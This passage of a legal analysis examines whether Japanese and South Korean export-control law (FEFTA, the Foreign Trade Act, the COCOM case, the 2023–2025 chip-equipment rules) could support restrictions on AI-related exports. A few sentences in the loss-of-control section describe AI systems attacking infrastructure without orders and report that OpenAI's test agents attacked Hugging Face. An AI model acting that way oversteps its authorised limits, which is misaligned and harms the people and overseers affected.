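Article 10 lets the Cabinet act without other countries. Ministers carry out its decision through Article 48(3) and similar provisions, and the government must then ask the Diet to approve the measures. If the Diet is not sitting or the lower house has been dissolved, the government must ask promptly at the next session. The measures apply in the meantime, but the government must end them promptly if the Diet votes to disapprove them.

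Finally, Article 51 lets the METI minister suspend shipments of particular goods, or to particular destinations, for up to one month if there is a "particularly urgent need", and it does not limit what kinds of need qualify. The minister could use it immediately after a serious AI accident, although a month's delay would matter little to a factory that had already waited much longer for its machine.

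### The exhibition case of 1969

In 1968 eight Japanese trade organisations were preparing an industrial exhibition for Beijing and Shanghai. They formed an association to run it and gave their Chinese partners a list of about 1,000 exhibits. The association applied for export approval in November, and on 13 January 1969 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, refused approval for 19 of the items, according to the judgment published by Courts of Japan.

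All 19 were on the embargo list of COCOM, the Coordinating Committee through which 15 Western-aligned states restricted strategic exports to communist countries. Its members made their agreements orally and kept them secret. Most of the refused exhibits were electronic equipment, which the organisers had expected to be the main attraction. The Beijing exhibition opened in March without them. The organisers sued the state for one million yen for the damage to their reputation, saying that their Chinese partners were so angry that the Shanghai exhibition had to be cancelled.

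At that time the Act listed only economic aims. The export order allowed the minister to refuse approval where necessary for the balance of payments or for the sound development of foreign trade and the national economy. MITI argued that the refusal met this test. Japan obtained almost 90% of its imported technology from Western countries and sent more than 30% of its exports to the United States. The ministry said that if Japan broke the COCOM agreement, those countries would retaliate and the economy would suffer.

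The organisers replied that MITI was pursuing foreign policy under an economic law. They said that if the government wanted to enforce the embargo, it should conclude a treaty or pass a statute, either of which would need the Diet's approval. They compared the minister to an official who refuses a licence for a public bath to prevent crime, which may be a good aim but is not the purpose of the licensing power.

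On 8 July 1969, the Tokyo District Court agreed with the organisers about the law. It treated the freedom to export as part of the freedom to do business, which Article 22 of the Constitution protects. Restrictions therefore had to be minimal, and officials had to read their powers strictly. The minister could refuse approval only where this was "purely and directly" necessary for economic reasons, such as balancing supply and demand or keeping order in the market. A non-economic reason did not qualify just because it had indirect economic effects.

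The judges then found that MITI's real reason for refusing the exhibits was COCOM, whose direct aim was to slow the growth of communist countries' potential military strength. They also held that the COCOM agreements were not treaties under either international or Japanese law, so the government could not rely on them alone to restrict its citizens' exports, and the refusal was unlawful. But the judges did not criticise the embargo itself, which they regarded as a political choice. They saw no difficulty in the government restricting the same goods under a statute that matched COCOM's purpose.

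The organisers received no damages, because the state had to pay only if the minister had acted deliberately or negligently. The judges found no negligence, since case law and scholarship had not settled the point and the minister had followed the prevailing interpretation within the government. They ordered the organisers to pay the costs. Because the government had won the case, it could not appeal against the court's rejection of its interpretation.

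The Supreme Court did not settle the question either. In a 1975 criminal appeal, a defendant argued that the COCOM controls violated Article 22 of the Constitution. The court did not have to decide this because it found that his goods lacked approval for reasons unrelated to the COCOM list (Supreme Court of Japan, 1975).

### Toshiba Machine and the amendment of 1987

The Act continued to give MITI only economic grounds for restricting exports of goods until a scandal forced a change. In October 1979 a Soviet trading organisation approached the Toshiba Machine Company about machine tools for making large ship propellers, according to *The export and provision of machine parts and technology*, a digest of the later criminal case. The company supplied machines that could cut along nine axes at once and described them falsely in its export documents. Earnshaw reported for Reuters that, according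 to US officials, the Soviet navy had used the machines to make submarine propellers quieter.

According to Yamamoto's presentation on the Toshiba affair, *激震・東芝事件から３０年*, Fred Iklé, a senior US defence department official, came to Tokyo in December 1986 and asked the Japanese government to investigate. Part of US nuclear strategy depended on tracking Soviet submarines, and the Americans feared they could no longer do so. The scandal became public in Japan in the spring of 1987, and the Diet amended the Act that September.

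The amendment raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and gave the Foreign Ministry a role in vetting applications. The more important change was a new ground for restricting exports. According to the National Academies in the United States, MITI could now restrict exports for international security as well as economic reasons. The Diet had passed the kind of statute that the Tokyo court had asked for 18 years earlier, and MITI no longer had to justify COCOM refusals on economic grounds.

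Since the amendment, a Japanese minister no longer has to give an economic reason for a security control, but Article 48(1) still requires a threat to international peace and security.

### What remains of the ruling

The 1969 ruling is a district court judgment, so it does not bind other courts, and the Diet has since changed the provisions it interpreted. But its constitutional reasoning does not depend on those provisions. Tagami and Morimoto's *外為法による輸出管理をめぐる論点*, an outline of disputed issues in export control, lists the case under the heading of FEFTA and the Constitution. It also notes the limits of using a statute that was not written as an export-control law.

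Tagami and Morimoto argue that because free export is the principle, the government has to prove its case when it uses the catch-all control to tell a company that an unlisted item needs a licence. They say it must show more than a possibility. They compare a vague fear that goods might be diverted to the observation that the earth is round, because such a fear applies to every export and is therefore no reason to stop one.

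The ruling is a particular problem for a government that hides its reason for refusing an export, because the judges heard officials' testimony and looked beyond the reason MITI had given. Suppose Tokyo Electron wants to sell a wafer-coating machine to an American chipmaker that supplies a commercial AI laboratory. If METI had listed the machine for military reasons but refused this sale because it thought AI was developing too quickly, a court could find that the minister had used the power for another purpose.

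It would also be risky for Japan to justify export controls by citing fear of American retaliation. A minister could point to the American MATCH Act and argue that Japanese companies would lose sales or technology unless Japan adopted matching rules. The court rejected almost the same argument about COCOM in 1969. The government would do better to explain how the exports threatened peace and security, as the present Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act allows.

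An unlawful control might also cost the state more today. In December 2023 the Tokyo District Court ordered the national and Tokyo governments to pay about 160 million yen over the arrest and prosecution of executives at Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of spray dryers, according to Jiji Press' *起訴取り消し訴訟、双方控訴 国と都は「違法捜査」不服* (2024). The judges found that the police and prosecutors had not made the enquiries needed to discover that the dryers were outside the controls. A Tokyo High Court judgment of May 2025 in the same case is now final, according to CISTEC's *大川原化工機事件に係る国家賠償請求訴訟の東京高裁判決（確定）の法解釈部分についての解説* (2025). These rulings concerned criminal investigations, not refused licences. Still, an official who misread the Act would be in a weaker position than in 1969, because the courts have already ruled against using a power for a purpose outside the statute.

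### Does "international peace and security" cover AI risks?

The Act applies most clearly to military use. If an army would use Japanese machines to make processors for weapons, both Article 48(1) and Article 25 apply on their ordinary meaning. The Cabinet still has to find that exports of that kind to that destination would interfere with international peace and security. It could hardly make that finding about sales to the US army while Japan depends on the United States for its defence.

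**Misuse.** The government already treats some private actors as a threat to peace and security. METI's *Security Export Control Handbook* lists keeping sensitive goods from terrorist groups and "others who might carry out activities of concern" among the purposes of the controls. METI also describes the controls as one of Japan's measures to prevent terrorist attacks. A cult that used AI to design a pathogen would be among the actors METI describes, even if no state were involved.

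But the handbook explains the ministry's policy and cannot broaden the Act. An exporter could point to other articles that mention domestic dangers separately. Under Article 23, the finance minister can intervene in outward investment that would harm international peace and security "or interfere with the maintenance of public order". Article 30, on imported technology, lists national security, public order and public safety as three separate concerns. Articles 25(1) and 48(1) mention only international peace and security. If that phrase included ordinary crime, legislators would not have needed the extra words elsewhere.

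This is a good argument against using Article 48(1) to stop AI-assisted fraud, for example, but it is weaker when the harm crosses borders on a large scale. A criminal gang that shut down hospitals in several countries could start a dispute between governments, particularly if one of them suspected another of sheltering the gang. Article 48(1) probably covers terrorism and the gravest international cyberattacks, but not misuse in general.

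**Loss of control.** The government could point out that Article 48(1) concerns an export's effect and does not mention anyone's intentions. An AI system that broke into foreign power stations without orders could disturb peace as much as one sent by a government. The victim might not know which had happened, and might retaliate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which made this kind of accident easier to imagine.

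The exporter would answer that accidents are a public safety matter, and that the Act mentions public safety in Article 30 but not in Article 48. The security controls date from an embargo on military rivals, and people had long associated the phrase "peace and security" with armed conflict. The exporter could add that METI cannot show that one coating machine makes an accident more likely, and that a mere possibility does not justify departing from free trade.

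The government's argument would work best for systems that could plausibly cause a conflict between states, and would fail for a system that harmed only its owner's customers. Article 48(1) is therefore a narrower basis for AI-accident controls than "public security" in Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, because "public security" includes a member state's internal security. No Japanese court has ruled on either argument.

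Japan has used export controls to slow other countries before. The Tokyo court found that COCOM aimed to slow the growth of communist countries' military potential, and the 1987 amendment gave the government a lawful way to pursue that aim. A minister might argue that a race to build more capable AI systems would itself endanger peace, because states would have less time to test the systems and more reason to strike first.

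But COCOM slowed one group of states to preserve another's military advantage. A control meant to slow AI development would also apply to allies and to companies with no military customers. To stop Tokyo Electron's sale, the Cabinet would have to find that equipping an American civilian chipmaker interfered with international peace, which would be an extraordinary finding for Japan to make on its own. The control would also be difficult to present as the minimum necessary if Japanese laboratories could keep buying the same machines.

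The economic grounds in Article 48(3) would not fill the gap. AI might well disrupt employment or cause a financial crisis, and a government could argue that preventing this serves "the sound development of the national economy". But if later judges kept the 1969 test, the economic reason would have to be direct. A shortage of coating machines in Japan would qualify, but the economic cost of an AI accident years from now in another country probably would not.

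### The Cabinet's own decision

Article 10 might support a wider reading, because it concerns peace and security in Japan and the Diet has to consider measures taken under it. The government has used it mainly against North Korea. According to Nakajima, Inaoka and Ohwada (2024), in *Sanctions 2024*, the reasons for Japan's unilateral ban on trade with that country include its abductions of Japanese citizens as well as its nuclear and missile programmes. The government has therefore already considered non-military harm to civilians when deciding what Japan's security requires.

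A foreign government carried out those abductions, but an AI accident would not be a government's deliberate act. The Cabinet would also have to show that the measure was "particularly necessary", not merely useful. It could probably do so if an AI system had attacked Japanese infrastructure and the same developer was still operating it, but it would have more trouble before any harm had occurred.

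The Diet's approval would strengthen the government's position politically and might make judges more reluctant to intervene, but it would not make an unconstitutional restriction lawful. It would also not be a new statute, because under Article 10 the Diet approves only measures that the existing Act permits.

### Why a signed agreement would be safer

Article 48(3) lets the minister require approval where this is necessary for Japan to "faithfully perform its obligations" under a treaty or other international agreement. The agreement need not concern peace, military goods or the economy. If Japan and other governments agreed to limit exports of chipmaking equipment to AI laboratories that lacked safety checks, the minister would only have to show that the agreement required the restriction. The government would not have to prove in court that a particular sale could lead to an accident,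 or persuade judges that "international peace and security" covers accidents.

This would also answer the main objection of 1969. The judges regarded COCOM as an informal understanding without legal force, so it could not justify a restriction by itself. In its pleadings the government had contrasted COCOM with two sources of binding obligation that it was already enforcing through export approvals:

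- the United Nations sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, which bound Japan under the UN Charter;
- an agreement on trade in cotton products, which had the force of a treaty although the government classed it as an administrative agreement.

The organisers disputed the legal basis for the first but not Japan's duty to comply with the sanctions. They argued that the UN resolution was the reason for refusing the exports and that FEFTA provided only the procedure. The present Article 48(3) makes that distinction unnecessary, because the Act itself now includes performing an international obligation as a permitted reason.

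Modern export controls also serve purposes less connected to war. METI's *輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令案 参照条文* (2022) reproduces Article 2 of the Export Trade Control Order, which requires the METI minister's approval to export goods listed in a second set of tables. Those tables cover goods that Japan restricts under sanctions on North Korea, as well as endangered species under the CITES convention, hazardous waste under the Basel Convention, and ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol.

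The Montreal Protocol is the closest parallel to an agreement on AI accidents. Exporters of refrigerants did not intend to damage the ozone layer, and each shipment had very little effect on it. But governments agreed that the combined effect was dangerous, named the chemicals and restricted trade in them. Japan could then control each export without proving what that shipment would do. An agreement on AI could address the pace of development in the same way, by limiting the total supply of processors or of the machines that make them.

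As with a treaty used to amend the EU list, the agreement would need to identify the goods and oblige members to restrict their export. It would also need to be binding, because a declaration that governments described as political would have the same problem as COCOM. Signature alone might not be enough if the text required ratification. The Constitution requires the Diet's approval for treaties, but the government can conclude some administrative agreements without it, and the cotton agreement suggests that these might also count.

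If governments could not agree on a binding text, Japan might still use another part of Article 48(3), which allows controls that help it contribute to "international efforts towards international peace". Nakajima and colleagues explain that Japan has used this basis to join the United States and the EU in sanctions on Russia without a UN resolution. The resulting export restrictions extend well beyond weapons, to oil-refining equipment, luxury goods and lorries.

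An informal coalition on AI could try the same approach, but it would have to show that its aim was international peace. That would again be difficult if its concern were loss of control or the pace of AI development. The Russian sanctions responded to an invasion, whereas members of a coalition to slow AI development might disagree about the danger itself. A binding agreement avoids that argument, but restrictions under it would still have to comply with WTO rules. Japan's 2019 controls on exports of chip materials to South Korea led to a dispute under those rules.

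## Japan's 2023 rules on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment

Since 23 July 2023, exporters in Japan have needed METI's permission to send 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment to any other country. The list includes machines that coat wafers for EUV lithography, so it covers the kind of sale in the Tokyo Electron example. METI relied on the security provisions of FEFTA, Articles 25(1) and 48(1). A minister who wanted to list equipment because of AI risk could use the same procedure, though the reasons METI gave in 2023 would help little.

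### An amendment to an ordinance

In late January 2023, journalists reported that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States had agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. On 14 February, METI minister Yasutoshi Nishimura told reporters that Japan had not yet decided to tighten its controls, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). He announced draft rules on 31 March. METI took public comments until 29 April and published the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect two months later.

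The process took less than four months from the draft because neither the Diet nor the Cabinet had to change anything. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) explains that the Cabinet's Export Trade Control Order already listed equipment for making and testing semiconductors. But exporters needed a licence only for machines that met the specifications in a separate METI ordinance. METI added specifications to that ordinance, raising the number of equipment categories from 10 to 33.

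In a notice to exporters, METI explained that "dry etching" includes etching with ions or with radicals, which are highly reactive atoms or molecules. METI also added controls on programs designed for using the new machines. It did not need to add the technology for designing and building them, because the ordinance already covered such technology for any listed machine.

A later minister could list more machines in the same way. The reason would still have to concern international peace and security, because the ordinance only fills in the details of a Cabinet Order made under the Act.

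### What the list covers

The 23 items follow the steps of making a chip. The examples in the table come from CISTEC's *半導体製造装置23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary of the draft amendment.

| Step | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that build up tungsten at the atomic level, using plasma |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that close gaps inside a thin film by heating it |
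| Lithography | 4 | Machines that coat wafers for EUV lithography and develop the pattern |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that cut deep, very narrow shapes |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

METI defined most of these machines by what they can do. For scanners with a light source of 193 nm or more, it used the same 45 nm resolution limit as the Dutch regulation, calculated with the same constant of 0.25. The 2023 text had no overlay limit, so it covered the less accurate immersion scanners that the Dutch government left uncontrolled until September 2024.

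Some etching machines need a licence if they remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Chipmakers use this difference to build gate-all-around transistors. They stack thin layers of the two materials and then etch away the silicon germanium, which leaves silicon sheets that the gate can surround.

Japan's list differs from the American one. CISTEC calculated that one of Japan's eleven entries for deposition equipment covered about 95% or more of what the United States then controlled under its main entry for such equipment. The other ten covered machines outside that American entry.

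### The reason METI gave

On 31 March Nishimura said that military use of advanced chips could prevent the maintenance of international peace and security, wording that closely follows Article 48(1). In its summary of the final rules, METI says their purpose is to prevent military diversion, and that they complement the Wassenaar Arrangement and take account of other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. Neither the summary nor the ordinance mentions AI.

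A journalist asked whether the minister was thinking of China, which the United States had named in its own rules. "We do not have any particular country in mind," Nishimura replied, according to METI's transcript. He said that Japan was not following the American measure and that the controls covered exports to all regions.

METI's announcement did not mention China or the United States, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*, but Jiji Press wrote in the headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that the ministry had exports to China in mind. *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment* (Hasegawa and Hiyama, 2023) reported that the announcement followed American pressure and that the Chinese government immediately objected. CSIS, which published English translations of the rules, noted that they nevertheless apply regardless of destination.

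CISTEC broadly supported the rules but, in its comments on the draft, asked METI to explain them more fully. It said METI had presented the rules as ordinary non-proliferation policy, but thought the real aim was to deter powerful states from overturning the international order by force, which the existing regimes were not designed to do. It also noted that some of the technology was five or six years old and already sold worldwide, and asked what military danger had emerged to justify controlling it now.

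The rules are probably lawful even though their apparent aim differs from the stated one. In 1969 the Tokyo court objected that MITI had pursued a security aim under an economic law. Deterring a state from using force, however, is a matter of international peace, whether or not the minister names the state. Article 48(1) also lets the Cabinet specify destinations, so the government could have named China. It presumably chose not to for diplomatic reasons.

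Nishimura also said that the rules were a control and not an export ban, and that officials would check each application for a risk of military use. If they found none, "exports will be permitted as usual", in METI's provisional English translation. By that account, a civilian chipmaker with no military customers should get the equipment, however dangerous the government thinks frontier AI is.

CISTEC's Japanese summary of the same answer is more cautious. In it, the minister says METI might approve exports in some cases where there was no risk of military use. Under that wording, officials could still refuse for another reason, although the minister did not mention one. A remark at a press conference doesn't bind later ministers, but an exporter could use it as evidence of why METI listed the machines.

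### One rule, several procedures

The licence requirement is the same for every destination, but the procedure is not. An exporter normally needs an individual licence for each shipment. A company with adequate internal controls can instead apply for a bulk licence covering many shipments. Three kinds are relevant:

- a general bulk licence, for less sensitive exports to a group of trusted countries;
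- a special general bulk licence, which reaches more countries but requires an export compliance programme;
- a specific bulk licence, for repeated exports to one customer with whom the exporter has a continuing relationship.

METI groups destinations and decides which of these licences can be used for exports to each group. Nakagawa and colleagues describe the arrangements for the new items as follows.

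| Destination group | Machines, and technology for using them | Technology for designing or making them |
|---|---|---|
| Group i-1, including the United States | General or special general | Specific |
| Group to-2 | Special general | Specific |
| Group to-3, including China | Specific | Specific |
| Group chi, including North Korea | No bulk licence | No bulk licence |

Exporters can use a general or special general licence for 42 countries and territories. According to CISTEC, METI started with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, left out Japan and Russia, and added Taiwan and Singapore. China is not a member, so METI could exclude it without writing a rule about China. But the changes for Russia, Taiwan and Singapore show that METI also made judgments about particular places.

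Nishimura acknowledged that about 160 countries, including China, were outside the group. A journalist at his press conference said China bought around 30% of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment. So the rules put a large share of the trade under closer scrutiny, while sales to the United States, South Korea and Taiwan could continue under simpler procedures. Nishimura said companies expected only a limited effect overall.

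The system suits a government worried about foreign armies much better than one worried about AI accidents, because American buyers are in the group with the easiest procedure. If Tokyo Electron holds a bulk licence covering the United States, METI does not have to approve each sale to an American chipmaker, and officials might never ask which laboratory will use the resulting processors.

METI can change which bulk licences cover an item without amending the ordinance. In April 2025 it revised its guidelines on bulk licences and moved some items from the general and special general licences to the specific licence, with a transition period until 28 November. A minister worried about AI could do the same for coating machines. Exporters would then need a licence for each regular American customer, and METI could ask what the customer's chips were for. But this would not give officials a lawful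 reason to refuse a licence.

The controls could also affect machines already sold, because the ordinance covers specially designed parts and accessories. CISTEC warned METI that if officials refused all such exports, Japanese companies could not maintain equipment they had sold. The government could block exports of parts after an AI accident, when blocking new machines would have little immediate effect. It would have to show that the repair itself threatened international peace, which would be difficult if the customer was a civilian factory supplying many unrelated firms.

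### Advanced chips and other additions

Within a year, on 26 April 2024, METI proposed changing the specifications of some of the 23 items and adding others that were ready for control. According to CISTEC, the additions followed the advice of a government advisory committee, which had recommended that allied countries control an item early once the regimes had finished discussing its technical details. METI told the public that several countries had already adopted similar controls, so companies would compete on fair terms.

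A larger revision took effect on 28 May 2025. METI added a control on integrated circuits that have a Total Processing Performance of 6,000 or more and can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with chips other than memory chips. This was almost six months before the EU added an entry with the same performance threshold to its common list.

To find the Total Processing Performance, an official multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. METI gives the example of a chip with two processors, each performing 200 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

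2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

This chip needs a licence if it also meets the data-transfer test. The measure does not depend on how the buyer uses the chip, so it could work equally well in a rule about loss of control or the pace of AI development.

The same revision added very low-noise signal amplifiers and equipment that cools to within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero, both of which support quantum computers. It also added more chipmaking tools, including machines that etch through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory. Another entry covers equipment designed to raise a listed scanner's output by at least 1%, as the Dutch regulation also does.

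METI needed no new Cabinet Order category for AI processors, because the order already had one for integrated circuits. The Cabinet had to act only where the order had no suitable category, which seems to have been true of the cooling equipment. METI published the detailed specifications on 3 April 2025, less than eight weeks before they took effect.

In its explanatory notes for the 2025 revision, METI named graphics processors, tensor processing units and neural processors under the chip entry, and counted artificial neurons among the computing units that the entry covers. These definitions help exporters decide whether a product is on the list. METI said the revision was meant to prevent the military diversion of important and emerging technologies. It treated AI processors as a military concern and did not suggest that a civilian developer's AI system might itself be dangerous.

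### The catch-all since October 2025

Unlisted goods come under the catch-all. Its controls for conventional weapons used to be fairly weak outside countries under a UN arms embargo, because an exporter to most other countries needed a licence only if METI had informed it of a concern. CISTEC wrote that some companies investigated their buyers and consulted the ministry before shipping, while others just shipped the goods.

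The government advisory committee concluded in April 2024 that the controls Japan had built up since the Cold War needed a new approach to unlisted items. METI consulted the public on a reform from 31 January to 1 March 2025. The Cabinet approved it on 4 April, and CISTEC gave 9 October 2025 as its effective date.

The reform made three main changes, as described by CISTEC:

- For ordinary destinations, exporters must consider whether the goods or technology will serve conventional weapons, and who the buyer is.
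- For countries under a UN arms embargo, exporters must consider the buyer as well as the end use.
- METI can inform exporters that they need a licence even for trusted countries, in order to stop diversion through them.

Japan's catch-all is now broader than the EU's in one respect, because the military trigger in Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation applies only to buyers in embargoed countries. Japanese law, unlike Article 4, could require a licence to export an unlisted component to a drone manufacturer in a country without an embargo. This would depend on whether the reform covered the component.

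Exporters still have to work out what a distant customer will do. In comments that METI published, one exporter asked how to classify the sale of a part, such as a robot that moves wafers, if it knew only that the part would go into a chipmaking machine. The exporter understood that the reform did not cover the machines themselves. An exporter trying to judge the risk of an AI accident would know even less, because the danger would depend on a model that another company might train years later.

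The new tests don't help with this because they concern weapons. They cover military uses of AI, such as a drone that selects its own targets. They probably don't cover a criminal gang that uses a model to attack hospitals, since the software the gang writes is hardly a conventional weapon. They also don't cover a developer that might lose control of its system or is working too quickly. The power to inform exporters about trusted countries doesn't change this, because its purpose is to stop goods from being passed on, and an American laboratory that used the processors itself would not be passing them on.

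### Could METI use this procedure for AI risk?

The 2023 rules would help a minister answer the likely objection that a chipmaking machine is too remote from any harm. CISTEC pointed out in its comments that such a machine does not become part of a weapon, and that the danger depends on the chips later made with it. METI listed the machines anyway, so the government has already accepted that an indirect danger can justify a licence requirement. No court seems to have reviewed that judgment.

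The rules would be much less helpful to a minister who wanted to restrict exports because of the danger of losing control of AI. Nishimura linked advanced chips to international peace through their use by armed forces, so the minister would need a different link, such as the risk that states would mistake an AI accident for an attack. METI's 2023 documents contain nothing to support that argument. The minister would have to make it for the first time and defend it against an exporter who could quote years of official statements about military diversion.

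METI could try to avoid the question by controlling a use instead of a weapon. CISTEC noted that the United States had done something similar by making the manufacture of advanced chips a controlled end use in its own right, perhaps because it is hard to tell whether a chip will have a military purpose. A Japanese equivalent might require a licence for any equipment that supports the training of frontier models. CISTEC preferred a list of machines because exporters would find it clearer. Either method would still need a reason permitted under FEFTA.

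A list of named companies would face the same limit. CISTEC asked METI to create such a list and thought the existing Act allowed it, since the ministry already publishes a list of foreign buyers connected with weapons of mass destruction. But CISTEC accepted that Japan could not simply adopt the American Entity List, which covers organisations that act against American security or foreign policy interests. METI could name an AI laboratory that worked for a hostile army, but to name one for poor safety testing, it would need evidence that the laboratory's systems endangered peace between states.

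The government's support for its own industry would also make a restriction based on pace look inconsistent. In February 2023 Nishimura described 1.3 trillion yen of support for advanced semiconductors, alongside investment in Rapidus, a Japanese company set up to make the most advanced chips. The government also funds AI under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, according to Mondaq's *International Trade 2024* (2024).

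## South Korea's Foreign Trade Act: strategic items and the general power to restrict trade

South Korean companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, so a minister who wanted to restrict exports because of AI risk would probably start with memory chips. Suppose SK hynix wants to sell them to an American company that designs AI processors, and the processors will go to a commercial laboratory with no military customers. The Foreign Trade Act gives the trade minister two ways to intervene. Article 19 lets the minister require a licence for strategic items, the South Korean term for goods and technology on the export-control list. Articles 5 and 11 let the minister restrict trade in ordinary goods for reasons that include protecting people's lives, health and safety.

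English versions of the Act can be out of date. The Republic of Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (2016) includes amendments only up to January 2016. The National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, made important changes in 2024, and KOCCA's *K-Content Law*, a guide for media companies, dates the latest amendment to 20 February 2024. Some articles also have new numbers. The power to revoke a licence was in Article 24-3 in 2016, but Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025) cites it as Article 19-7.

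The general powers seem to have changed less. KOCCA's summary still lists war, natural disasters and international peace as grounds for restricting trade. The 2016 wording is therefore a reasonable guide to Articles 5 and 11, but a court would apply the current Korean text.

### Article 19 and the meaning of national security

Article 19(1) requires the trade minister to designate the goods and technology that need controls "for maintaining international peace and security as well as national security". The minister must consult the other ministries concerned and, in the 2016 wording, follow the principles of the international export control regimes identified in a presidential decree. The minister then publishes the list in a notice, which needs no vote in the National Assembly.

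An exporter could read "as well as" to mean that a control must serve both purposes. On that reading, a danger confined to the United States would not justify a listing, but one that could reach South Korea over the internet might.

Kim Wan-ki's 2026 article on the constitutional limits of economic-security laws, *경제안보 관련 법률들의 헌법적 근거와 한계*, describes two constitutional-rights cases in which the Constitutional Court interpreted "national security". In a 1992 decision on military secrets, the court took the term to include the state's independence, its territory, and the working of its laws and institutions. In a 2018 decision on conscientious objectors, it observed that the concept was expanding to cover natural disasters, social disasters and terrorism.

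An AI system that shut down South Korean power stations would fit the 2018 description, even if no one had ordered it to. A South Korean minister therefore has a better argument than a Japanese one, because Japan's main security provisions mention only international peace and security. But the 2018 case was about whether the duty of national defence could include non-military work, not how far a minister may restrict exports. Kim Wan-ki would also limit the economic side of national security to measures essential to keeping the economy going.

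Officials decide licence applications under guidelines for maintaining "international peace and security, national security, etc." (Article 19(4)). The duty to follow the regimes' principles appears in the paragraph on listing, not this one. So even if memory chips were listed for military reasons, an official could argue that national security, in the wide sense of 2018, justified refusing a sale to a careless laboratory. The official would also have to find support in the guidelines, which are in a presidential decree.

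Lee writes in *South Korea's Export Control System* that three authorities issue licences. Chambers identifies them as the trade ministry, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, and the Defence Acquisition Programme Administration, which deals with military buyers. SK hynix would apply to the trade ministry.

A licence requirement can apply to sales to close allies. In 2022 the Daegu District Court imposed a suspended fine of 3 million won on an online seller who had sent an aircraft part to a buyer in the United States without a licence. The ministry can also vary the procedure by country. In August 2019, during a dispute over chip materials, it proposed a new category for Japan, with a review period of 15 days instead of five, according to a translation published by CISTEC.

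Article 19 also covers transfers of listed technology, even those that do not cross a border. If a South Korean engineer teaches a listed process to a foreign colleague in Seoul, that can count as an export. Under the 2016 text, a presidential decree specifies which transfers count.

### The amendment of 2024 and the decree

Until 2024 the Act tied the list to the four regimes, in which a single member can block a new entry. On 25 January 2024 the National Assembly added another basis for listing, "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto", according to Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change*. The change was due to take effect six months after promulgation.

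The amendment could help an informal coalition on AI. The regimes are themselves non-binding, so governments that agreed on a list of AI hardware without a treaty would resemble them in form. An exporter would object that "equivalent" refers to the aim as well as the form. The regimes exist to control weapons and the goods that help to make them, whereas the coalition would aim to prevent accidents at civilian laboratories. The minister's case would be stronger if the coalition also had a security purpose, such as keeping AI tools for cyberattacks from terrorists.

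Chambers reported a more ambitious change, a July 2024 amendment to the Act's Enforcement Decree that gave the government a legal basis for unilateral controls, independent of the regimes. The month seems to be wrong, because the official list of amendments (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, 2024) shows none between those of 19 December 2023 and 8 October 2024. Chambers may have meant a draft that the government adopted in October.

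A decree also probably could not create a unilateral power. Under Article 75 of the Constitution, a presidential decree may deal only with matters that an act has specifically delegated, or with the details needed to carry out an act. The amended Act refers to the regimes or to equivalent multilateral cooperation, which would not cover one government acting alone. The safer reading is that the minister can go beyond the four regimes only together with other governments. If the minister listed memory chips because of AI risk and no other country had agreed to do the same, SK hynix could argue that the listing had no basis in Article 19.

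### What the recent list changes rested on

In December 2024 the ministry proposed adding 21 items in fields such as quantum computing, ultra-low-temperature cooling and 3D printing. It based the list on discussions within the regimes and pointed out that many countries already had similar controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*. The ministry published the final notice on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

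The ministry probably needed the new basis for at least some of the 21 items, although Chambers describes them all as covered by the regimes. Wassenaar's members had discussed controls on quantum computers, for example, but had not agreed on them. Chambers wrote in August 2025 that the government had not yet made any independent designation. So the government has probably used its power to list items through equivalent cooperation, but had not by then used the power that Chambers describes as independent.

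A further revision makes it clearer how the 2024 amendment is used. On 13 July 2026 the ministry, by then the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, proposed changes to align the list with the regimes and "comparable multilateral cooperation", in the words of BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). The ministry expected the changes to take effect on 1 September 2026.

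The existing entry for AI chips used the same thresholds for Total Processing Performance and data transfer that Japan adopted in 2025. The proposal would drop the data-transfer test, so a fast processor with slow connections would also need a licence. The new entry's code, 3A501.a.16, is the same as the EU's. The ministry also proposed new entries for chipmaking equipment, including pellicles for EUV lithography and several kinds of deposition machine.

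None of these changes appears to have been based on the dangers of AI itself. BKL attributes them to international coordination, and in 2024 the ministry cited international peace and national security. The new threshold would not settle the memory example either, because Total Processing Performance measures calculations and a memory stack stores data. Unless another entry already covers high-bandwidth memory, the minister would need to write one and find other governments that had agreed to it.

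The proposal would also move an existing promise by exporters into the notice. If a company comes to doubt who its customer is or what the customer intends to do with the goods, it must suspend the exports and consult the ministry, even after it has received a licence. This would help against misuse, because SK hynix would have to suspend shipments if it learned that a customer was supplying a criminal gang. The rule would be less useful against accidents, because a company might have no doubts about who a laboratory is or what it is doing.

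### The situational licence

South Korea calls its catch-all a situational licence. In the 2016 text, Article 19(3) applies to unlisted goods that could easily serve to make, use or store weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the buyer or end user intends such a use, or suspects this because of one of the warning signs in the Act. For example, the buyer:

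- refuses to explain the end use;
- has no experience in the relevant field;
- declines installation or training;
- demands unusual secrecy.

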